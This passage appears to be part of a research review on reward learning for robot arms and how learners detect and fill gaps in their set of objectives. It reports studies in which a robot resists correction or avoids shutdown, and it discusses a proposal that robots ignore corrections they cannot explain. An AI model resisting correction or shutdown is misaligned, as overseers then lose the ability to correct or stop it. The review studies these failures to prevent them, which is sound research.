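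The broad prior still depends on a weaker form of the representability assumption. A designer no longer has to list the right features by hand, but the hypothesis space still has to contain the person's real objective. If it does, the system can eventually correct a wrong belief, and Russell is right that this is a large improvement over giving the real objective zero probability. But the correction may not come soon enough. Suppose the cup arm's prior includes a hypothesis that predicts the person's 70% rate of downward pushes exactly, but makes it a million times less likely than the wrong hypothesis that predicts 80%. Each push provides an average of 0.028 nats of evidence for the correct hypothesis, so it takes about 490 pushes for the two to become equally likely. Until then, the arm has little reason to let her stop it.

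A broad prior over objectives also doesn't fix a wrong model of how people's behaviour reflects those objectives. If the system interprets every use of the off switch as human error, it won't learn what was wrong from more presses. Shah raises this possibility too. If the system also has a broad prior over models of human behaviour, it faces Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, in which the same actions fit opposite objectives. In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) argues more generally that an AI agent may not value learning, and that even one that does may not learn people's actual preferences.

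*The Specification Trap* (2025) adds that assistance games represent uncertainty about which utility function a person has, but not about whether a utility function is the right way to describe what she wants. For example, even a prior over all Markov rewards leaves out the wish that a robot take turns between two people. *The Oversight Game* (2025) describes a system called AssistanceZero that helped effectively in the video game Minecraft with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. This is progress on the computational problem, but a person could still care about something that none of those goals describes.

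Deference can fail even when the robot can represent the person's objective and the person is perfectly rational. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) proved in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* that a robot with private information sometimes does best by avoiding shutdown. For example, if the robot's camera shows that a path is safe but the person can't see it, she might reasonably stop a delivery she would have wanted. Letting the two communicate never lowers the best result they can achieve together, but limited communication can make the robot defer to her less often.

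## How can a learner detect that its set of possible objectives is too small?

The cup arm resists correction because it is wrongly confident, and Bayes' rule does not show when all of its explanations are poor. Checking how well the best explanation fits would help, but a learner can get a good fit even when its objectives leave something out. In the earlier push example, changing one number was enough to match 70 downward pushes in 100 exactly, because the software recorded only whether each push lowered the arm. The method of Bobu and colleagues also uses the direction and force of each push. Someone who only wants the arm lower has no reason to spend effort pushing it sideways, so a sideways push suggests that the person also cares about something else.

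### The easiest push with the same effect

If the robot can find an easier push than the person's that would have changed everything it measures in the same way, the person probably meant to change something it doesn't measure. Ideally, the software would compute a joint probability distribution over the weights θ and the rationality coefficient β, but this takes too long while an arm is moving, so Bobu and colleagues split the calculation into four steps.

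The software records the push u as a list of torques, one for each of the arm's joints, and computes the resulting path. It then searches for u*, the push that gives the known features the same values as u does with the smallest total effort ‖u*‖² (the sum of the squared torques). If the arm measures only height, u* is roughly a push straight down.

The second step estimates β from the wasted effort, ‖u‖² − ‖u*‖². If the person wanted exactly the feature values she produced, the standard choice formula makes the probability of her push roughly proportional to

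β^(k/2) × exp(−β(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²))

where k is the number of joints. The exponential falls as β grows, and falls faster the more effort she wasted. The factor in front rises with β because a careful person's pushes cluster tightly around u*. Taking the logarithm and setting its slope to zero gives the value of β that makes the push most probable:

β = k / (2(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²))

Suppose a person pushes an arm with seven joints, and the push has ‖u‖² = 10. If the easiest equivalent push has ‖u*‖² = 9.5, she wasted almost no effort and β is 7. If ‖u*‖² is 2, β is about 0.44. Roughly, the push can be split into a downward part and a sideways part, whose squares add up to 10. In the second case, she pushed twice as hard sideways as down, which makes little sense if she wanted to lower the cup.

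Third, the software turns β into a probability that the correction is relevant, meaning it concerns a feature the robot knows. This step requires calibration data from people whom the researchers told what to correct. Suppose values near 0.44 were ten times as common among irrelevant corrections as among relevant ones. If the two kinds were equally likely beforehand, the probability of relevance is 1/11, or about 9%.

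The last step scales the ordinary update by a factor w between 0 and 1:

new θ = old θ + αw(φ(ξ_H) − φ(ξ_R))

When w = 1, this is the rule that caused the cup arm to learn incorrectly, and when w = 0, the weights don't change. In the example, w would be about 0.09, though the exact value also depends on how well the change in features fits each possibility.

The estimate of β also depends on how hard she pushes. If she pushes in the same direction but twice as hard, every squared effort roughly quadruples, so β falls to about a quarter of its value. The efficient push above would then have a β of 1.75, while a gentle version of the sideways push, with ‖u‖² = 1 and ‖u*‖² = 0.2, would have a β of about 4.4. So a light push about something the robot can't represent may look more relevant than a firm push about something it can. The calibration averages over this effect but doesn't remove it.

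### Tests with people

Bobu and colleagues first checked whether β separates relevant corrections from irrelevant ones. They asked twelve people to correct a seven-joint arm as it carried a cup, by changing its distance from the table, its distance from the person or the angle of the cup. The arm didn't learn during these sessions. Afterwards, the researchers computed what β would have been if the arm had known about different subsets of the features, so the same push could count as relevant in one calculation and irrelevant in another. They estimated β separately for each feature because people often disturb a second feature by accident.

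β was significantly higher for relevant corrections than for irrelevant ones (F(1,521) = 9.91, p = 0.0017). Estimates for irrelevant corrections were mostly close to zero, while those for relevant corrections varied widely because some people push more precisely than others. A high β is therefore better evidence that a correction is relevant than a low β is that a feature is missing. The 521 degrees of freedom reflect many estimates from the pushes of only 12 people.

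The second study tested whether the estimate improves learning. Another 12 people taught the arm four tasks with both the ordinary update and the cautious one. In two tasks the arm carried the cup too high, and in the other two it held the cup at the wrong angle. In one task of each pair, the arm's possible objectives included the feature that needed correcting. Before each task, participants saw the faulty path and then the path they should teach. The researchers measured regret, defined here as the difference in feature values between the path the arm took and the path it should have taken.

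The cautious update led to significantly lower regret when the correction concerned a feature missing from the arm's model (p = 0.001), and the weights also shifted less. When the model included the feature, the two methods did about equally well (p = 0.9991), so caution seems to have done little harm.

Participants noticed less unintended learning. The paper reports p = 0.0046, but the test statistic printed beside it, F(1,7) = 9.15, corresponds to about 0.02. Participants did not report a significant difference in whether the robot completed the task as they wanted or understood what they wanted. One would expect this from a method that prevents unintended learning without teaching the robot what people want.

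The conditions were favourable. Participants were 18 to 30 years old, most had technical backgrounds, and each knew exactly which path to teach. The calibration came from the same kind of arm doing the same kind of task. Someone at home, by contrast, may want several things at once and have only a vague idea of the right path.

### Extending the test to demonstrations

The test for wasted effort doesn't carry over directly to demonstrations, because a demonstration isn't a small change to an existing path. But the researchers can analyse a demonstration after the lesson, so there is time to compute the joint belief about θ and β, which was too slow for corrections. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* tries 19 combinations of weights with nine values of β from 0.01 to 100. It compares each demonstration with 1,500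 other paths that the arm could have taken.

A very low β works as a "none of the above" option. At β = 0, the model treats the person's choices as random, so every path has a probability of about 1 in 1,500 whatever the weights are. If her path has a probability of one in a million under every objective at high β, it is nearly 700 times as likely under the random explanation as under any of those objectives. These low probabilities would cancel out in an ordinary update, but here they lower the learner's confidence because one of the competing explanations is that no objective in the space explains her behaviour.

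Twelve people guided a robot arm from a cupboard to a table with a laptop on it. The arm's three features were efficiency of movement, distance from the table and distance from the laptop. It had no feature for distance from the person.

| What people tried to do | Did the arm have the feature? | What the software inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Keep away from the laptop | Yes | The right objective with high confidence from 10 of the 12 demonstrations |
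| Keep away from their body | No | Low confidence in every objective |
| Keep away from their body, starting from another position | No | From some demonstrations, high confidence that they wanted to avoid the laptop |
| Keep the cup close to the table | Yes | No clear answer from a single demonstration, but the right objective from all 12 |

The results in the first two rows match what the method is designed to do. In the third row, some paths that avoided the person also happened to avoid the laptop, so the wrong objective explained them well. Other demonstrators took a more direct path past the laptop, and their demonstrations gave low confidence. Pooling all 12 lowered confidence in the laptop explanation, but that explanation remained slightly ahead.

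In the last row, the feature added up the cup's height at every point on the path, so the best path by that measure drops to the table at once and then moves along it. Most people lowered the cup gradually instead. The arm had a feature for what they wanted, but its formula didn't match their idea of doing it well, and from a single demonstration this mismatch can look much like a missing feature.

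### Missing, or present but wrong?

A robot that adds a feature after every correction it can't explain may accumulate many near duplicates. *Diagnosing and Augmenting Feature Representations in Correctional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lourenço, Bobu and colleagues, 2023) describes a robot that has learned to avoid a laptop in one position and then finds it in another. The learned feature still describes the old position, so when someone pushes the arm away from the laptop, β (the robot's estimate of how well its features explain the correction) is low, even though the robot has already learned the relevant concept.

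The software tests whether any of its existing features would explain the push if the laptop had not moved. It shifts both the planned path and the corrected path back by the distance the laptop moved, then estimates β again for each feature. If a feature now explains the push, the software moves that feature along with the laptop. If none does, it infers that a feature is missing and requests demonstrations.

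In the simulated example, neither of the robot's two features changed around the laptop's new position. After the shift, the push reduced the laptop feature from 20.13 to 18.6 and left the feature for a vase, which was far from the arm's path, at zero. The software therefore linked the laptop feature to the object that had moved. The paper demonstrates the idea on an arm that people corrected with a cursor, but doesn't measure how often the diagnosis is right. It also assumes that each correction concerns one feature and, in the method's basic form, that the robot knows which objects have moved.

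People can also tell the learner what is wrong. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) presents FLEX, which uses a language model to check whether the robot's current features cover a correction such as "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!" If they don't, the language model names a new feature and writes the code to compute it. FLEX can also broaden a feature, for example from laptops to all electronics, or remove one that no longer seems relevant.

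The tests compared FLEX with a method that could only add features, scoring behaviour from 0 (worst) to 1 (best possible). The add-only method scored 1.00 when the robot was only missing a feature, but 0.59 when it also had an irrelevant one. A learner that finds the missing feature can still fall short if it puts weight on an irrelevant one.

When a person complains about the laptop in words, the robot does not have to infer the motive from a push. But a language model decides whether the existing features are sufficient, and it answers only yes or no. If it wrongly answers yes, the robot adjusts the weights on those features instead of adding the missing one, which is the mistake the β test was meant to catch.

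### Learning where the mistakes happen

An agent can also look for situations where it tends to go wrong, without explaining why. In *Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues (2018) consider agents trained in a simulator that leaves out some feature of the real world. Their example is a self-driving car whose simulator had no ambulances. A road with an ambulance and a road without one look the same to the car, so it confidently keeps driving in both cases.

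A situation, as the agent perceives it, is a blind spot if the agent's action is unacceptable in at least one real situation that looks the same to it. One report of an unacceptable action is therefore enough to prove that a blind spot exists, but reports of acceptable actions can't rule one out, however many there are. For example, if an ambulance is present in 1% of the situations that look alike to the agent, there is about a 37% chance that 100 independent checks will all miss it.

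The method collects judgements of the agent's actions, estimates how unreliable those judgements are, and trains a classifier to predict blind spots in situations that nobody has judged. The agent asks for help in the predicted blind spots. The prediction works only if the missing feature correlates with something the agent can perceive. For example, a car with no concept of an ambulance might still learn to be careful around large vehicles of a certain colour.

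Ramakrishnan and colleagues tested this with a simulated expert in two simple games. In a version of Flappy Bird, the agent flew between pipes but could not see whether they were copper or steel, and flying high near certain copper pipes carried a large penalty. The table shows the results with a lenient expert, who objected only to the more serious mistakes.

| How the agent decided when to ask for help | Share of decisions where it asked | Reward |
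|---|---|---|
| It always asked | 100% | 12.7 |
| It learned from corrections | 14% | −125.4 |
| It learned from demonstrations, treating any difference from the expert as a possible mistake | 23% | −186.5 |
| It never asked | 0% | −316.2 |
| It learned from demonstrations after the expert had cleared the harmless differences | 5% | −373.5 |

Learning from corrections earned the second-highest reward, far behind always asking, and took fewer questions than the next best method. The last row is more surprising, since better information about the demonstrations made the agent do worse than if it had never asked. The expert flew low from the start. The early differences between its choices and the agent's were harmless by themselves, so marking them as safe removed the agent's reasons to ask. The agent then flew high, into situations that the expert had never visited and so never warned it about.

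Flawless demonstrations can be a poor way for an overseer to find gaps, because a competent person avoids the situations where the gaps matter. Watching the agent act and interrupting it is more informative, though this could be dangerous in a real car.

A blind-spot map shows where to be careful but not which feature is missing. *Overcoming Blind Spots in the Real World* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2019) adds a step that searches demonstrations for important features that the human uses and the agent lacks. This search still needs a source of candidate features, as does the method of Merker and colleagues, which looks for features that vary widely across demonstrations.

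### Clumsy people and flexible learners

A low β can mean that a feature is missing, that the person is clumsy, or that the standard formula does not accurately describe how she chooses. *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy* (2021) applies the idea to robots that help someone steer, and acknowledges that a very erratic operator pursuing a familiar goal might seem to have a new goal. Lourenço and colleagues leave to future work the problem of distinguishing a missing feature from a wrong model of the person.

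More data can help. In the demonstration study, pooling all 12 paths led the learner to the right objective when people wanted the cup close to the table, and lowered its confidence even further when they wanted the cup away from their bodies. But if everyone lowers the cup gradually, collecting more demonstrations won't remove that flaw.

The confusion could be unfair to some users. An arm calibrated on steady-handed students may respond less to the pushes of someone with a tremor than to other people's, even if it has the right feature and she is pushing for an ordinary reason. This is a guess, because neither user study included anyone with a tremor.

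How a robot should respond to a low β depends on how it interprets β. In the off-switch game, a low β means that the person makes many mistakes, which is a reason to overrule her. Bobu and colleagues use β to measure how well the robot understands her, so a low value is a reason for the robot to doubt its own model. The same push could therefore make one robot less willing to defer and another more cautious.

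High confidence can also mislead, as the paths around the laptop showed. The journal paper on demonstrations describes this as perhaps its biggest limitation and says it will likely get worse as hypothesis spaces grow, since some objective will nearly always explain a single piece of feedback. The effort test has a similar problem. With seven joints and seven independent features, there is generally no nearby easier push that changes all seven features in the same way, so u* equals u, no effort counts as wasted, and β is infinite whatever the person wanted. Testing one feature at a time avoids this, but each extra feature raises the chance that one will line up with the person's push by accident. The obedience test in the previous section also stops working when the robot has many features.

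To remedy this, the journal paper proposes using more varied feedback, so that no single wrong objective can explain all of it. This would plausibly work for a large neural network too, but the experiments used one simple task with a handful of features, so they don't show how much feedback a large network would need.

### Silence and ignored corrections

All of these tests need feedback related to the gap. If the person always sits at the far end of the table, the arm carrying the cup never comes near her, so she never pushes it away. FLEX likewise depends on someone watching the robot, noticing the problem and describing it. Lourenço and colleagues go further. If nobody corrects the robot after an object has moved, their software treats the move as unimportant. Given the reasoning about blind spots, silence is weak evidence at best. Someone may say nothing because she is satisfied, because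 she wasn't looking, or because she has given up correcting a robot that doesn't respond.

The cautious update could lead people to give up on correcting the robot. When a person pushes the arm away, it yields for a moment. If the software classifies the push as irrelevant, it changes nothing and the arm returns to its planned path. She has to push again on every delivery, and the software can explain each push no better than the last. The arm still comes too close to her, although this is better than having it scrape along the table because the software misinterpreted her push.

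The journal paper suggests that a robot working close to someone might ignore corrections it can't explain and carry on. That seems a poor default for anything that can do serious harm, because a correction it can't explain may be the most important one. For robots that share a task with a person, the paper makes a safer suggestion, which is to stop and ask what the person meant if confidence is low for every objective. In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (2020), when the robot's confidence, β, falls below a threshold, it stops adjusting its existing weights and starts learning a new feature from the person.

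## How can a system ask people about what it is missing?

A robot that can't explain a correction can stop and ask for help, but it needs to ask for the kind of help it can learn from. If the cup arm has no feature for distance, guiding it by hand through another delivery gives it more behaviour it can't explain. If it has the feature but nobody has taught it how much distance matters, one good demonstration or a few comparisons may be enough, provided the person thinks about distance while giving them.

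### Teaching a new feature

*Feature Expansive Reward Learning* handles the first case with a feature trace, in which the person guides the arm from a place where the missing feature is strong to a place where it is weak. To teach the cup arm about closeness, she would hold the cup right beside her and move it away until she felt comfortable, then repeat this from other sides and heights.

She doesn't have to put a number on anything. Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features*, point out that people are unreliable at giving exact values and that the robot would need a very large number of them. With a trace, she only has to get the order right, so that each position has less of the feature than the one before. A trace of 31 positions contains 465 ordered pairs, so ten such traces supply 4,650. A small neural network then learns a value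 φ(s) for each position s, using

P(s has more of the feature than s′) = exp(φ(s)) / (exp(φ(s)) + exp(φ(s′)))

This is the standard choice formula with a feature in place of the reward, so it allows for some unsteadiness in the person's hand. If training used only the order of points within each trace, the learned feature could fall from 5 to 3 along one trace and from 2 to 0 along another. Training therefore also pushes the feature towards one shared value at all the starting points and another at all the end points.

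The robot adds the new feature with a weight of zero and goes back to the push it couldn't explain. Suppose closeness added up to 12 along the arm's planned path and 7 along the path after her push. With a step size of 0.1, the new weight is 0.1 × (7 − 12) = −0.5, and from then on the arm plans paths that stay further from her. The robot changes only the weight of the feature that the push affected most, so it doesn't also start carrying the cup lower.

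Traces also cover positions that demonstrations miss. Someone demonstrating how to carry coffee past a laptop never holds the cup over the keyboard, so the robot gets no examples of the cup being much too close. A trace about the laptop starts with the cup in that position.

Bobu and colleagues first tried this with an expert teaching six features to a real arm. The arm needed only four traces each to learn two of them well, height above the table and distance from a laptop. It needed more for a complicated feature that penalised passing between two objects. They then compared the method with deep inverse reinforcement learning, in which a neural network infers the whole reward from demonstrations and raw measurements. In each of three tasks, the arm lacked one feature that mattered. The rewards learned from traces were closer to the true reward at every amount of data, up to ten traces or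 ten demonstrations (F(1,595) = 335.5, p < 0.0001), even though the demonstrations contained more recorded positions.

Traces had one advantage in this comparison, because the expert already knew which feature was missing and taught exactly that, while deep inverse reinforcement learning had to find it. Bobu and colleagues also accept that the latter method might catch up if given more data. But collecting more data takes people's time, so a method that needs less data is useful.

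They also recruited 12 people new to the method, who gave ten traces for each of three features by dragging a simulated arm with a cursor. The resulting features were much closer to the expert's than to random ones. When the arm lacked only one feature, the novices' features led to better rewards than deep inverse reinforcement learning did. When the arm had to learn all its features from novices, the method had no reliable advantage, even though an expert's demonstrations taught it how to combine them. This was a hard test, because all of the competing method's data came from an expert using a real arm. Still, the method seems better suited to filling one gap than to building a whole objective.

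The novices all had a technical background, and the experimenters told them which features to teach. Someone who has just pushed a robot arm away has to work out for herself what bothered her. Bobu and colleagues think it is fair to assume she knows, but say that something like comfort may be too abstract for anyone to trace. A strict boundary would also be awkward to teach, because the feature changes all at once, with no gradual path to follow.

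### Asking for another demonstration

In the second case, the robot can represent the feature, but the person neglected it while teaching. *Robots That Know What to Ask*, by Merker and colleagues, describes Ambiguity-Sensitive Querying, a method that looks for neglected features in the demonstrations. A feature's value should vary little across demonstrations if the person pays attention to it, and widely if she ignores it.

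For example, suppose a person gives five demonstrations with the cup at heights of 10, 11, 10, 9 and 10 cm and average distances from her of 15, 60, 35, 80 and 25 cm. The variance is 0.5 for height and about 708 for distance, but these can't be compared directly because distance has far more room to vary. The method therefore simulates demonstrators who care about different combinations of features and records how much each feature varies when they care about it and when they don't. If the variance of distance is usually near 100 for simulated people who care about it and near 800 for those who don't, a variance of 708 suggests that she neglected distance.

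A wide spread could mean either carelessness or indifference, so the robot asks the person about it. In the user study, it said "I am uncertain how to handle [feature]" and invited the person to show it again while focusing on that feature.

The robot then has two sets of demonstrations that are reliable about different features, and it combines them using a separate rationality coefficient βᵢ for each feature. The first set has a low coefficient for distance and high coefficients for everything else, and the new set has the reverse. So if the person concentrates on distance in the new demonstrations and lets the cup tilt a little, the robot doesn't conclude that tilting is fine.

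In simulation, where each lesson began with ten demonstrations that neglected one or two features, this generally worked better than asking about features at random. The robot had less room to improve when the neglected feature was height above the table, because paths that did well on the other three features could also stay close to the table, so the reward was already high at the start.

Merker and colleagues also had 12 people teach a real robot arm to carry a mug. Each person gave new demonstrations under three conditions.

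| What the robot did before asking | Average change in reward | Workload, from 0 to 100 | People who liked it best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named the neglected feature | +0.021 | 25.6 | 5 |
| Gave no guidance | −0.018 | 28.1 | 2 |
| Showed the path it would take | −0.016 | 28.3 | 5 |

The differences in reward were statistically significant (F(2,22) = 14.94, p < 0.001), while those in workload and preference were not. The effect on reward was small, though. On this scale, 1 is the whole range between the worst and best paths in the test set, and naming the feature gained about 2% of that range. The robot also named the right feature every time, because the researchers chose it. The study therefore measures how people respond to a correct diagnosis, but not how often the diagnosis would be correct with real people.

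Most of the gain seems to come from how the robot weighted the new demonstrations. It applied the special weights only after an explanation, because without one there was no reason to assume that the person had focused on the neglected feature. When the researchers applied those weights in all three conditions, the differences between conditions were no longer significant (every p ≥ 0.183). When they removed the weights from the demonstrations that followed an explanation, the gain of 0.021 became a loss of 0.017.

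The explanation is still worth keeping because it justifies the weights. After hearing it, people also mostly reported emphasising the feature that the robot had named, whereas after watching the robot's path they often picked the wrong one. But the method is meant for someone who has overlooked a goal, and participants had little chance to do so because the researchers told them all four goals of the task beforehand and repeated them before each condition.

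The wording of the request was also a problem, because people interpreted it differently. When the robot said it was uncertain about distance to the laptop, some people showed it how to stay as far away as possible and others how close it could safely work. In the task about distance from a person, the standard deviation across participants rose from 0.022 without guidance to 0.099 with the explanation. A robot that pooled demonstrations from several people might treat that spread as another sign of neglect.

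Asking for a demonstration also assumes that the person cares about the feature. Someone who has no preference about distance but has to give a demonstration "focusing on distance" will probably still produce some pattern, and the robot may learn a preference they don't have. Merker and colleagues suggest that a future version could first ask whether the person cares about the feature.

### Asking for comparisons

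Asking someone to try again may not help much if she found it hard to attend to everything the first time. In a sequel, *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker and colleagues have the robot produce the behaviour instead. It shows her two paths, and she picks the better one.

The difficulty is choosing which two paths to show. A standard method starts from what the robot learned from the demonstrations and picks the question whose answer should reduce its uncertainty the most. Suppose two paths differ only in closeness to the person, by 2 units, and β is 1. If the weight θ₃ is equally likely to be 1 or −1, she would choose the closer path 88% of the time under one value and 12% under the other. Her answer would then provide about 0.47 bits of information, where 1 bit would settle which value is right. But if careless demonstrations have left the robot with only 0.1 and −0.1 as likely values of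 θ₃, those percentages become 55% and 45%, and the same question provides only 0.007 bits. The robot will probably ask about something else, even though this is the question it most needs to ask.

The sequel therefore edits the robot's beliefs before any questions begin. It sorts the features into three groups and treats each differently:

- For well-taught features, it keeps what the demonstrations showed.
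- For neglected features, it throws that away and treats all weights as equally plausible.
- For features that a language model considers irrelevant, it puts the weight near zero, more firmly the more often the model gives that answer when asked ten times.

Nearly all the remaining uncertainty is then about the neglected features, so the usual rule for choosing questions picks pairs of paths that differ in those features. The robot can also tell the person which feature to focus on when she answers.

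In simulation, the edited beliefs led to better behaviour than the standard method, by an average of 13.0% after five questions and 11.3% after ten across 20 set-ups. The largest improvement was 30.8%, after four questions, in a scene where a robot arm carries a utensil past a stove and the demonstrations neglected both the utensil's distance from a person and whether it pointed at her. A version that only pushed irrelevant features towards zero did less well, which suggests much of the benefit comes from discarding the misleading lessons.

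Discarding information is risky if the software is wrong about which features were neglected. When it mistook a well-taught feature for a neglected one, it threw away good information and needed answers from the person to recover it.

Telling people what to focus on had mixed results in simulation. When the demonstrations had neglected one feature, this instruction helped for the first few questions and then made things worse. If someone considers only distance, for example, their answer doesn't show how much height they would give up for it. As the answers accumulated, the weight on distance grew at the expense of the other weights.

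The sequel's user study also had 12 participants, who answered ten questions per task about simulated paths. Both the edited beliefs (F(1,11) = 126.68) and the explanations (F(1,11) = 71.92) significantly improved the learned reward. They were about equally useful alone and worked best together. Participants found the questions easier with an explanation and reported less workload, but they didn't significantly prefer having one. One participant wasn't sure how much to prioritise the named feature over the others, a problem that also appeared in the simulations.

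These effects are much larger than those in the earlier study, though the conditions were more controlled. Every participant started from the same simulated demonstrations, and the robot received the true grouping of features instead of inferring it. So the study shows that good questions help once the robot has identified what it is missing.

Comparisons seem to be less physically tiring. Participants rated the physical demand at 3.8 out of 100, while people who guided the arm by hand in the earlier study rated it at 31.7. The difference in overall workload was not significant. The two experiments had different participants, so their ratings are only roughly comparable.

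The lessons and comparisons were simulated, but Merker and colleagues also ran the learned rewards on a real arm carrying a knife through a kitchen with a cat on the counter. After ten comparisons, the standard method still brought the knife noticeably closer to the cat if the demonstrations had neglected the cat. With the edited beliefs, the arm kept clear of it. The example also shows why the researchers asked about simulated paths. To learn what someone thinks of a knife passing close to a cat, the robot has to show her one, which would be dangerous with a real knife and cat.

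### Letting a language model choose

People can sometimes say what matters more easily than they can demonstrate it. *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek et al., 2025) combines demonstrations with short instructions such as "Stay away from the laptop". The robot represents each moment with 19 numbers, which give the position and rotation of its hand and the positions of a person, a laptop and the table. A language model reads the instruction and marks which of the 19 numbers are relevant.

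The simplest way to use the marks would be to delete everything else. Hwang and colleagues use a gentler method, in which training adds a little random noise to each supposedly irrelevant number and penalises the reward model if its score changes. If r(s) is the score for a moment s, and s⁽ʲ⁾ is the same moment with noise added to number j, the penalty is

Σ (1 − mⱼ) × |r(s⁽ʲ⁾) − r(s)|

where mⱼ is 1 if the language model marked number j as relevant and 0 if it didn't. Training balances this penalty against how well the reward explains the demonstrations, so strong evidence from the demonstrations can override a mistaken mark.

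The test was whether the learned reward was higher for the better of two paths. The method did up to 15% better than an earlier one that gave the reward model the instruction without any marks, and it needed up to 4.7 times fewer demonstrations. Deleting the unmarked numbers worked well when the marks were perfect but poorly when they came from the language model.

Real instructions are often vague. If someone says only "Stay away", a second language model compares her demonstration with the shortest path between the same two points and infers what she was avoiding, which it did correctly 76.4% of the time. Hwang and colleagues take this idea from Peng and colleagues (2024), who found in *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations* that contrasting demonstrations with a robot's ordinary behaviour helps recover what a person intended. Merker and colleagues cite the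 same work as an example of using a language model to produce the features themselves from a task description.

Hwang and colleagues also measured how accurate the marks were.

| Instruction | Share of marked numbers that were relevant | Share of relevant numbers that were marked |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 79% | 100% |
| Vague | 53% | 91% |
| Vague, then clarified by the language model | 71% | 88% |

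If the language model marks an irrelevant number, the reward model may learn a coincidental pattern, which more data can correct. Failing to mark a relevant number is worse, because training then discourages the reward model from responding to something the person cares about. Clarifying the instruction greatly reduced the first mistake but not the second. About 12% of the relevant numbers still went unmarked, so the language model would occasionally create a new specification gap. The gentler penalty makes lasting harm less likely but doesn't rule it out.

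On a real robot arm, the gap in quality between the paths chosen using the learned reward and the best available path was 44.8% smaller than with the earlier method. This is better evidence than accuracy on pairs, which poorly predicted behaviour in Tien and colleagues' experiments. But the robot could only choose from a fixed set of recorded paths, and the simulated tests in both papers by Merker and colleagues worked similarly. None of these robots could therefore have found behaviour as strange as the spinning arm in Tien and colleagues' reaching task.

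### Who writes the list?

All these methods except feature traces start with a list that somebody has already written. Ambiguity-Sensitive Querying starts with four to eight features, and Masked IRL with 19 numbers. If the person minds the noise of the arm's motors but noise isn't on the list, the software can't measure how much it varies between demonstrations, choose two paths that differ in it, or ask a language model whether it is relevant. These methods therefore still make the representability assumption, which now holds only if whoever wrote the list included everything the person cares about.

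That is arguably a better place for it, because the author of a list only has to name what might matter, not decide how much, and adding a feature takes little effort. Someone else can also read the list and notice an omission, which is much harder with the weights of a neural network. A designer could also use a language model to generate hundreds of features they wouldn't have thought of.

But a longer list also produces more false alarms. Suppose the variance test has a 5% chance of wrongly flagging each well-taught feature, independently of the others. With four features, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 19%. With 100 features it is over 99%, and the robot would ask about five pointless questions. Features that nobody cares about make this worse because they naturally vary a lot, so Merker and colleagues have a language model remove them first.

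The filter can also create gaps. The language model is instructed to judge what "a typical human" would consider necessary for the task, and to reject a feature if its importance is unclear. This is a reasonable way to avoid bothering people, but it works against anyone with an unusual wish. In the simulated coffee task, distance from an apple on the table counts as a distraction, so the robot won't ask its owner about it even if she is halfway through painting that apple and doesn't want it knocked.

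The sequel keeps the apple's weight near zero instead of removing the feature, so in principle her choices could still change that weight. But the robot picks questions about other things, and if it has told her to focus on one feature, it assumes her answers contain no information about the rest.

A listed feature can also measure the wrong thing. In the kitchen test, "distance from the stove" meant distance from the centre of the cooktop. A stove is large, so the arm could pass close to its edge while the software recorded it as far away. Anyone checking the list would be reassured to see "distance from the stove" on it.

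One approach is to learn the reward without named features. Mehta and Losey (2022), in *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, train several neural networks to score what the person did above slightly altered versions of it. They report that the robot learns tasks more accurately than with existing methods, particularly when the task is new or unexpected. The robot can also choose paths that should reduce its uncertainty about the reward and ask people to rank them.

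The networks still depend on what the robot measures. In Mehta and Losey's example of assembling a chair, the robot measures the positions of its joints and the objects around it. Feature traces have the same limit. The network that learned from them used 27 numbers giving the positions of the arm's joints and nearby objects, together with the rotation of its hand. Training on positions and rotation together was surprisingly difficult because of accidental correlations, so the researchers used only one or the other for each feature. That worked because they knew which kind of measurement each feature needed. Bobu and colleagues point out that any finite set of features rules out some possible rewards, however powerful the network that combines them.

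Giving a robot a list of measurements still assumes less than giving it a list of features. If the robot tracks where everything is, it can in principle learn about the distance between any two objects without anyone naming that distance in advance. But asking a clear question is harder without named features. A robot that is uncertain about a named feature, such as "distance to the laptop", can ask about it directly. A network with no named features can only show two paths and ask which is better. Using several networks doesn't help with a missing measurement. If none of them receives any information about noise, noise won't make their outputs differ, so their disagreement won't lead to a question about it.

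In all three user studies by Bobu, Merker and their colleagues, the researchers told participants what to teach or what mattered before the robot asked for anything. The studies show that people can teach a feature or answer a question about one, but they don't test whether people can tell the robot about a feature that neither they nor the designer had thought to mention.

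## Do language models that understand human values remove the problem?

A language model trained on a large share of what people have written has encountered most things a robot's designer might forget to list. It can explain why people don't want hot coffee swung past their faces, even though nobody gave it a feature for that. The representability assumption, which fails easily for a robot arm with two features, may therefore hold for most of what people care about when the learner is a language model.

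### The optimistic case

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), including Yudkowsky, long argued that it would be hard to tell a machine what people value. *The Value Learning Problem*, by Soares, warned that a superintelligent machine would act as programmed, but that its program might fit people's intentions poorly. In a 2017 talk, Soares used the scene in *Fantasia* where Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. The scene shows a specification gap because the broom's objective left out other things Mickey cared about.

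In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Matthew Barnett (2023) argues that GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, showed that this part of the problem was easier than MIRI had thought. GPT-4 usually did what users meant instead of what they literally said, and gave reasonable answers to ethical questions. Barnett did not expect near-future AI systems to fail badly at tasks like filling the cauldron.

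Barnett distinguishes understanding values from specifying them. A system that merely understands values might lie about them or stay silent. To specify them, people need a function they can query for the value of any outcome. Barnett thinks people could soon use a language model as that function, and that it would judge whether outcomes are good or bad about as reliably as an ordinary person. He does not claim that GPT-4 cares about human values or has completely solved the specification problem.

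Robotics offers some support, since the language model in Hwang and colleagues' experiments picked out most of the measurements that mattered to a person.

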